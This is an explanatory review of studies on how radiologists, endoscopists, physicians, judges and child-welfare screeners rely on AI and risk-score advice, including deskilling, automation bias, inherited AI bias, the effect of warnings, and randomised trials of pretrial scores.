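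The radiologists saw only 50 example cases beforehand, so they had little time to learn how the AI performed. A few months with regular feedback might have taught them when to discount it. The calculation also leaves out who would be responsible for a case that no person had read. It covers one algorithm from 2019 and two broad kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. A better AI would probably lead to more cases being automated, and one with access to the clinical history would leave radiologists with less to contribute.

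Radiologists with AI did well in MASAI, which seems to contradict the conclusion, but its AI also decided how many radiologists should read each mammogram, so it divided up the work as well as giving advice. The form of the advice may also matter, because a mark on an image shows a radiologist where to look and a 55% probability doesn't. No trial here compared the two forms, so this is a guess, though it fits Sánchez's finding that AI has helped doctors more reliably with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, where the advice is usually text.

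### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom endoscopists found at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer got cancer.

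*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some patients. The endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. If the patients were comparable, about one in 17 had an adenoma that the same doctors would have found before but now missed.

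The main objection is that the study doesn't show that using AI caused the fall in detection. It was observational and compared two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed, such as which patients came in, how busy the clinics were, or which patients the doctors examined without AI. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked without AI throughout, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs confirming.

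A lower rate would also not prove that the endoscopists had lost skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's box and searched less actively on days without the AI. An eye-tracking study by Troya and others found that endoscopists' eyes travel less when the AI is on, which suggests that they search less widely. That habit might fade soon after the AI is removed, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

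In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how using AI affected endoscopists' later performance without it. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, with it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

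| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's detection rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Of the 13 endoscopists, six found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more, and two found about the same number, roughly what chance would produce.

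Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The endoscopists in Budzyń's study were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. This fits a habit better than a lost skill. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, who are the group to compare with the Polish doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it.

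The Norwegian result is also less certain than one might expect from 5,013 examinations. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer in the last phase. The group's examinations in that phase came, on average, about a year and a half after those in the first. Beginners would normally improve in that time, which could have hidden a loss. Their patients in the last phase were also older, and older patients have more polyps. After adjustment for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times what they had been before the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.34. The Polish drop, to about 0.73 times the earlier odds, lies just outside that range, but a smaller drop could fall within it.

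Other evidence is also inconclusive. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from trainees who had learned with AI, but it is a retrospective study of only six endoscopists. Clinics have reason to check their doctors' unaided detection rates from time to time, but they can't yet reliably predict whether those rates will fall or by how much.

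### Disagreement and blame

Radiologists can also become less willing to overrule an AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while their hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%.

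As with the military analysts, a low rejection rate can't show whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking it as carefully. Patients' mortality did not change, which rules out a disaster, but a modest number of mistaken diagnoses would hardly have affected it. The differences between radiologists are more informative, because some rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been relying on the AI appropriately.

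Fear of blame is another reason to give in to the AI. In a 2026 experiment, 282 people acted as mock jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged. They blamed the radiologist less often if the radiologist had read the scan alone and then again with the AI's result than if the radiologist had read it only once, with the result already on the screen. The radiologist missed the same abnormality in both versions, but had visibly formed an independent opinion in the first.

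A radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has an incentive to accept the AI's flags when reading with it from the start, because following a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary test, while dismissing a correct flag may lead to a lawsuit. Reading first without the AI should make it safer to disagree with it, although the experiment measured what jurors thought, not what radiologists did. Two readings also take longer than one, so a hospital that bought AI to save time may not want to pay for both. A recorded first opinion could also count against a radiologist who was right at first and then deferred to the AI.

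## Physicians who get treatment and diagnosis advice from AI

A radiologist who doubts a mark an AI made on a scan can look at the scan again, but physicians often can't check treatment advice that way, because the evidence arrives after they decide and depends on what they chose. If an AI predicts that a drug won't help a patient and the physician withholds the drug, nobody finds out what it would have done.

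### Physicians and a meaningless label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI had sorted their patients wrongly. The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch errors like this in healthcare. The researchers recruited physicians online and analysed the results of 223, who averaged more than ten years' experience.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 invented patients one at a time, each with a label from an AI. The AI labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

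Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

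| | Experiment 1: drug works equally well for all | Experiment 2: drug works for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

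In the first experiment, the physicians gave the drug to about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive than in the favoured group. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five more of those patients would have recovered if the physicians had treated both groups alike. On average, the physicians rated the drug almost exactly right for these patients but overestimated it for the favoured group. In the second experiment, physicians rated a useless drug nearly as highly as those in the first experiment had rated a useful one.

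### How a wrong label can seem right

The physicians' choices changed what they saw. The table below shows how many patients a physician who treated at the average rates would have in each category.

| Experiment and label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 |
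| 1, less sensitive | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21 of 30 |
| 2, less sensitive | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21 of 30 |

In the first experiment, about 19 of the patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" recovered, compared with 14 of the others. The whole gap arose because the physician gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. Among patients who got the drug, 70% recovered in both groups, so the gap doesn't confirm the AI's labels, even though it appears to.

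When the drug was useless, the same number recovered in each group, so the totals would not mislead anyone. However, the physician would remember about 16 "highly sensitive" patients who took the drug and recovered, and only eight patients in the other group who did. To discover that the drug did nothing, the physician had to compare treated and untreated patients, but had left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

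A causal illusion is the mistaken belief that one thing causes another. It is most likely when the supposed cause and the outcome are both common, which is partly why Vinas and colleagues chose the 70% recovery rate. People would probably find it easier to notice that a drug is useless if few patients recovered without treatment.

The ratings for the "highly sensitive" group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments, which was 70. Perhaps many physicians reported roughly that percentage and ignored the untreated patients. This would explain why a useful drug and a useless one got almost the same rating. It wouldn't explain why the ratings for the other group were about 20 points lower, because 70% of treated patients recovered there too.

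Physicians who gave more of the drug to "less sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them, with correlations of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. They may have rated it higher because they had seen more patients recover after taking it, or used it more because they had begun to think it worked.

An earlier experiment helps to separate the effect of the label from the effect of people's own treatment choices. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave 99 members of the public the same task with the useful drug, and randomly assigned them a tight or an ample budget. People with a tight budget gave less of the drug to the patients labelled "barely sensitive", and rated it as less effective for them. According to a statistical analysis, they rated it lower because they had given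 fewer doses. People with an ample budget treated the two groups at similar rates but still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, so the label itself affected their ratings.

That study did not describe the labels as coming from an AI. The public and the physicians showed much the same pattern, so these results are no evidence that an AI's label is more persuasive than any other official-looking one.

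### Whether the physicians were being unreasonable

Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the labels. Physicians learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease. Nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and many probably assumed that it had.

In the first experiment, physicians also had limited evidence against the labels. A physician who had treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other could not have ruled out a modest difference in how well the drug worked, so it was defensible to keep some trust in the labels. The ratings in the second experiment are much harder to defend. By the end, a typical physician had seen about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients recover at the same rate, which is enough to rule out a benefit anywhere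 near 47 points, let alone 68.

Physicians' opinions about AI did not predict how closely they followed the labels. In the first experiment, they rated this AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who rated it higher did not treat the two groups more differently, and neither did those with a more positive attitude to AI in general.

Learning could be easier in real practice than in the experiment, because physicians normally know a patient's history and can draw on what they know about the disease. It could also be harder, because they rarely see 60 outcomes in a row, each within seconds of the decision, and some patients never come back. The participants reported their own profession, which the researchers checked only with further questions. Neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels, so it isn't clear how much of the useless drug's high rating came from the AI.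 But the 20-point gap between the two groups of patients did come from the labels, since nothing else distinguished the groups.

### Errors that outlast the advice

Switching off a faulty AI may not undo its influence. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. An AI's suggestion, "positive" or "negative", appeared above each image. The suggestion was right for 50 of the first 60 samples and wrong for all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

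In the first of three experiments, 169 psychology students got an average of 2.21 of those ten samples wrong with the AI and 0.69 without it. The second experiment, with 199 people online, added a phase in which everyone worked without the AI. People who had the AI got 35% of the critical samples wrong while using it, compared with 6% for people who never had it. After it was turned off, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the group that never had it.

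The third experiment, with 197 people, reversed the order for half of them. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong with it and 33% wrong afterwards without it, a drop too small to be statistically reliable. Those who started alone got only 7% wrong, but this rose to 37% with the AI, so doing the task well by themselves for forty rounds gave them no visible protection.

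Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors may have lingered because people were slow to start looking carefully again, or because they had picked up a new rule from the AI. People's answers to five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells favour the second explanation. These samples were new to everyone and had no right answer. Carelessness alone would not push the answers in one direction, but people who had used the AI were more likely to classify the samples the way it had classified the critical ones (3.72 times out of five in the third experiment, compared with 2.65 for people who had not used it yet).

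The paper says that biased advice can influence people in the long term, but the unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so the experiments only show an effect that lasts minutes. Participants did not have to be physicians, and comparing amounts of two colours takes no medical knowledge. Someone with years of training in reading tissue might stop following the AI's rule sooner, or never adopt it.

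Other researchers have found similar effects. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves in several kinds of task. Vicente and Matute's later work cites a case study by Kwong and others in which clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions changed how they made decisions, apparently without intending to.

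### What warnings changed

A warning is a simple way to reduce errors like these. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings with the same tissue task. The table gives the share of critical samples (those where the AI's advice was wrong) that people misclassified while the AI was on and after it was off.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
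|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: 198 people online | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 14% |
| 3: 243 people online | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | The same warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

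Students in the first experiment did best when they read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. However, the only reliable difference between groups was that these students did better than those who had read nothing about accuracy, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI. They did not do reliably better than students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, so the evidence for emphasising an AI's errors rather than its accuracy is weak.

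The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people with the AI made about eight times as many errors on the critical samples as people without it. Once the AI was off, only the people who hadn't read the warning differed reliably from those who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other. The warning may well help people recover from a faulty AI, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the two averages, 15% and 24%.

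In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people with the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and both groups put its error rate at around 20%, close to the true 17%. Ignorance of the AI's faults therefore doesn't explain the errors that remained. These participants could have identified the wrong suggestions by looking at the cells every time, but reading a message once at the start did not get them to do so. In Skitka's cockpit simulator, even the word "Verify" next to every directive had made no difference.

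Ignoring the AI altogether would also have led to mistakes. In the third experiment, the AI gave correct advice on samples with 40% dark cells. People working alone misclassified 13% of these samples, compared with only 3 to 5% for people with the AI.

### Chatbots and diagnosis

Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) can propose diagnoses, argue for them and answer questions, rather than only giving physicians a one-word label to accept or reject. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) gives the results of a randomised trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, that tested whether such a chatbot helps. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases using their usual reference sources, either alone or with an LLM. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could easily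 be chance. Physicians took 519 seconds per case with the LLM and 565 without it, which was not a reliable difference either.

The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians who had it gained very little, even though it did better than they did, which suggests that they relied on it too little. We can't tell from the scores whether they rejected its correct answers or never asked the questions that would have produced them. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

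Physicians might gain more from a chatbot if they learned how to use it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial intended to test this in Pakistan, from December 2024 to May 2025, with 60 licensed physicians who had taken a course on AI. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), recent work suggests that LLMs may help physicians more when physicians receive such training.

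Training also has to help physicians when the chatbot is wrong. Another trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to get either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot. Those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

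Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, even though they were free not to ask for any. The training may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no group without the chatbot, so the lower scores could mean that the errors misled physicians who would have done better alone, or only that these physicians missed out on the good advice the others got.

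Earlier studies did include decisions without advice, though they did not use chatbots. In one described by Vicente and Matute, clinicians choosing antidepressants for patients in written scenarios were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none. In a study by Adam and others, biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies, while people without advice showed no such bias. These results make it more likely that wrong advice in Pakistan also did harm, rather than merely failing to help.

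### Reasons, timing and real errors

A chatbot's explanation could help a physician spot a wrong answer or make that answer more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations made the students more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern would appear if explanations simply led students to follow the advice more often. In that case, whether explanations improve decisions overall would depend mainly on how often the algorithm is right.

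Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own opinion. The researchers expected physicians to do this less than laypeople, but physicians did it too, especially when they saw an LLM's explanation first. In both of Vinas's experiments, physicians saw the label before deciding. Vinas says this is usual in practice, but it may also have made the labels more influential.

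*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested an LLM that made its own mistakes, unlike the chatbot in Pakistan, whose errors were planted. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (false statements made up by the model) in 6.5% of its responses. Many of these were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and the model corrected itself when the cardiologists questioned it. Cardiologists who used the model made fewer errors overall than those who didn't, and reviewers more often preferred their assessments.

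This doesn't contradict the result from Pakistan, because rare errors can mislead physicians without outweighing the benefit of good advice, as in breast screening. The 6.5% may be too low, since the cardiologists using the model could report only the hallucinations they noticed. The trial judged the quality of assessments, which doesn't establish that patients were healthier as a result.

In most of this research, physicians received a finished description of the patient, but in a real consultation they have to gather the information themselves. The *Real-Time* study tested an AI that listened to simulated primary care consultations and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. It also found a sign of overreliance. An early suggestion could prompt a useful question that the physician would have missed, but it could also lead the physician to stop asking about other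 diagnoses. The physician would then miss answers that might have contradicted the AI, much as withholding the drug hid its effect in Vinas's experiments.

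## Judges and caseworkers who see a risk score

Courts and child-protection agencies now give officials risk scores to help them make predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court if released before trial. An official can check the facts behind a score but not the prediction, because it concerns something that has not happened yet. If a judge keeps the defendant in jail until trial, the judge never learns whether that person would have come back.

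### What a pretrial score predicts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides at a brief hearing whether the person can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score to help with this decision. By 2020, dozens of jurisdictions, including three entire states, had adopted a scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, 2020). The PSA uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender.

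It rates the person's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest or citation, each from 1 to 6, and flags whether the person has a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. A second set of rules, which each place adapts to its own laws and policies, turns these results into a recommendation. The last two measures predict arrests rather than crimes, so an innocent person who is arrested counts as a failure, while someone who commits a crime without being caught counts as a success.

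In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff looked up the people arrested each day in criminal justice databases and printed a sheet with the risk scores, the recommendation and the record behind them. The sheet went to the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the commissioner, the court official who presides over these first hearings. A commissioner typically saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, for three to seven minutes each. The commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from the lawyers about the person's record, home, family and job. If the prosecutor agreed to release without payment, the commissioner ordinarily ordered it.

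The printout was therefore a small part of the hearing. Judges could also consult it when they reviewed someone's bail later, but few did. One judge who did told Greiner and colleagues that he looked mainly at the two scores and the record. He paid little attention to the recommendation, or to the violence flag, because he didn't know how the flag was calculated.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes Dane County's test of the PSA as the first real-world randomised trial of such a score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers. The commissioner got the PSA printout for even-numbered cases and decided odd-numbered cases without it.

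The researchers studied one decision, whether to require a signature bond or cash bail. A person with a signature bond promises to return to court and pays nothing up front, while a person with cash bail must deposit money with the court before going free. The decision doesn't fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay the bail and some people with signature bonds are held for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

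In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. Staff calculated the PSA recommendation for every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it.

| PSA recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
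| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when commissioners had seen it and 69.9% when they had not. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the recommendation changed which defendants had to pay but hardly changed how many, since the commissioners issued 705 signature bonds in each group.

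The judges often did not follow the recommendation. When the recommendation was cash bail, they required it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it.

### Comparing decisions when some outcomes are missing

A judge can mistakenly give a signature bond to someone who then gets arrested again, or require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The researchers can count the first kind of mistake but not the second, because nobody sees what the person would have done without the bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

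Researchers can't see which people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, so they can't count the needless cash bails in either group. But random assignment lets them estimate the difference between the groups. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and each of these people gets either a signature bond or needless cash bail. So if one group has a larger share of people who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, its share of needless cash bails should be smaller by about the same amount.

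The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new arrests, which the team later updated slightly, show how this works.

| | Without the printout | With the printout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

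Signature bonds that ended in an arrest fell by 1.1 points. Signature bonds that went well rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bails must have fallen by 0.7 points. Together, these two kinds of mistake fell by about 1.7 points.

That difference could easily be due to chance. On these counts alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about nine points to a rise of five or six. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjust for each case's characteristics and find no significant change in the commissioners' error rate. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a trial of this size could still miss a worthwhile improvement of a few points.

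The method assumes that the printout affects what people do later only through the bail decision. That may not have been quite true, because according to Greiner and colleagues, the county's pretrial office normally used the recommended level of supervision for people whose cases had a printout and its own judgement for everyone else. Two similar people with the same bond could therefore have had different supervision because their case numbers ended in different digits.

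### Score alone against judge alone

No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone. But the researchers know what the PSA recommended in every case, so they only need to compare the cases in which the commissioner decided differently.

In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the recommendation was cash bail but the commissioner gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. If, for illustration, 130 of these people stayed out of trouble and 65 did not, following the score would have meant 130 needless cash bails that the commissioners avoided. In another 89 cases, the recommendation was a signature bond but the commissioner required cash. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond, but at most all 89 cash bails were needless. Following the score would therefore have produced at least 41 more needless cash bails than the commissioners did, whatever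 the missing outcomes were.

The total number of mistakes is harder to settle. In the 195 cases, the score would make 130 mistakes and the commissioners made 65. In the other 89, either one could be wrong every time. Overall, the score could make anything from 24 fewer mistakes than the commissioners to 154 more. (The real analysis narrows the range by using the cases with a printout as well.)

For new arrests, the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bails than the commissioners' decisions, while the difference in missed risks was generally not statistically significant. Which is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. Commissioners deciding alone clearly did better than the score if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in an arrest. If the two are equally bad, the result for all cases together is ambiguous. Ben-Michael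 and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better.

The best simple rule for deciding when commissioners should see the printout was to show it only for people with the violence flag and relatively high scores. This would have reduced mistakes by about one case in 100.

Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the facts behind the PSA and asked for a decision. The model is old by now and had neither the police officer's account nor anything the lawyers said, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a newer system with the full file would do.

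### The full results, and why so little changed

The first-year data covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the final report, which followed people for two years. The printout again moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. Most of the others who lost a signature bond got cash bail of $500 or less.

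The person had a new arrest or citation before the case ended in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% of cases without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. This evidence has the selective labels problem too. If commissioners released the high scorers who seemed safest and held the rest, the scores would look less informative than they were.

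The other explanation is that requiring cash bail instead of a signature bond made little difference to how people behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way with either. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have improved outcomes much.

The meaning of "accuracy" in the comparisons above is also in doubt, because the method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested after release on a signature bond. That includes people who would also be arrested after paying bail, for whom bail would not prevent an arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that accounting for what would happen under either decision would require stronger assumptions.

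The printouts may also have influenced decisions made without them. The same commissioners handled cases with and without printouts, and someone who has seen hundreds of printouts may learn which facts raise a score. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Imai and colleagues tested for this carry-over and found no evidence of it, but *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) notes that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

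The average may also hide different effects on different people. In the first-year data, the printout seemed to make commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, although gender plays no part in the score. Among women, 84% got a signature bond with the printout and 79% without it. Among men, the figures were 72% and 74%. Imai and colleagues call this only suggestive, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

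The Dane County result covers only one place and one score, but it seems to be typical. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in courts and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Court records from Kentucky and other states

Most research on scores in court uses existing records instead of random assignment. Some of these studies, including Albright's study of Kentucky and Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, compare decisions on either side of a score cut-off, or across courts that adopted a score at different times. They cover far more ordinary practice than a randomized trial in one county, but they rely on the assumption that nothing else changed at the cut-off or when the score was adopted.

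*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research on pretrial risk scores, which reformers had expected to reduce jail populations sharply and permanently. Studies found either no effect or a much smaller one, which researchers largely attribute to wide variation in how far judges followed the recommendations.

Albright found that the gap between how often Black and white defendants went to jail grew after Kentucky adopted a risk score, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the score's recommendations more often, and judges overruled low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

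If judges in some counties follow a risk score more often than judges in others, the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants can widen even if every judge treats the two groups identically. In an invented example, a score recommends release for 100 white and 100 Black defendants. Eighty of the white defendants and 20 of the Black defendants are in a county where judges follow 90% of the recommendations. The rest are in a county where judges follow 60%. Across both counties, judges release 84 white defendants and 66 Black defendants.

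The second reason looks more like unequal treatment because it concerns defendants with similar scores. But court records don't contain everything a judge heard, so part of the difference could come from facts that the score left out.

In Maryland, people made mistakes when working out the sentences recommended to judges. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient but discount those that were too harsh. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite this as a rare study of how officials respond to mistaken recommendations in real cases, and they found another chance to study this in child protection.

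### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gets about 15,000 calls a year reporting possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county can't investigate all of them, and an investigation burdens the family, so call screeners decide which reports to pursue.

Since August 2016, the screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, the courts and behavioural health services. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and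 the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

For a time, some of the scores were wrong because a fault made database queries return zeros instead of information about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

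The screeners did use the tool to choose which reports to investigate. The share they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many as it can, but among reports that should have had the mandatory label, it rose from 58% to 71%.

They also did well when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score made an investigation mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. So the fault seems to have caused few omission errors.

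The results were less encouraging when scores were too high. Screeners investigated 57% of the reports labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, so they overruled the mistaken labels somewhat more often. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find the same clear difference for scores that were too high.

### What the screeners knew

The screeners had heard the call, which the score didn't take into account. They could also look up the family's records themselves, which were correct even when the score was wrong. Every screener in the early period had learned to do the job without a score. Skitka's students also had accurate gauges beside a faulty aid, but they had to attend to a joystick at the same time.

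The screeners may have gotten these results without noticing the mistakes. Someone who relies mostly on the call and the family's records, and uses the score only to settle a few close cases, will often make decisions that fit the correct score better than the displayed one, and might never suspect a fault. Whether screeners notice makes little difference to the families, but a county that wants its staff to report faults can't assume that they will.

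The recalculated scores may also make the screeners' judgment look slightly better than it was. Some differed from the displayed scores because information about a case, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator, changed later. If an investigation turned up information that raised the recalculated score, screeners would appear to have spotted a risk that nobody could have seen at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the fault.

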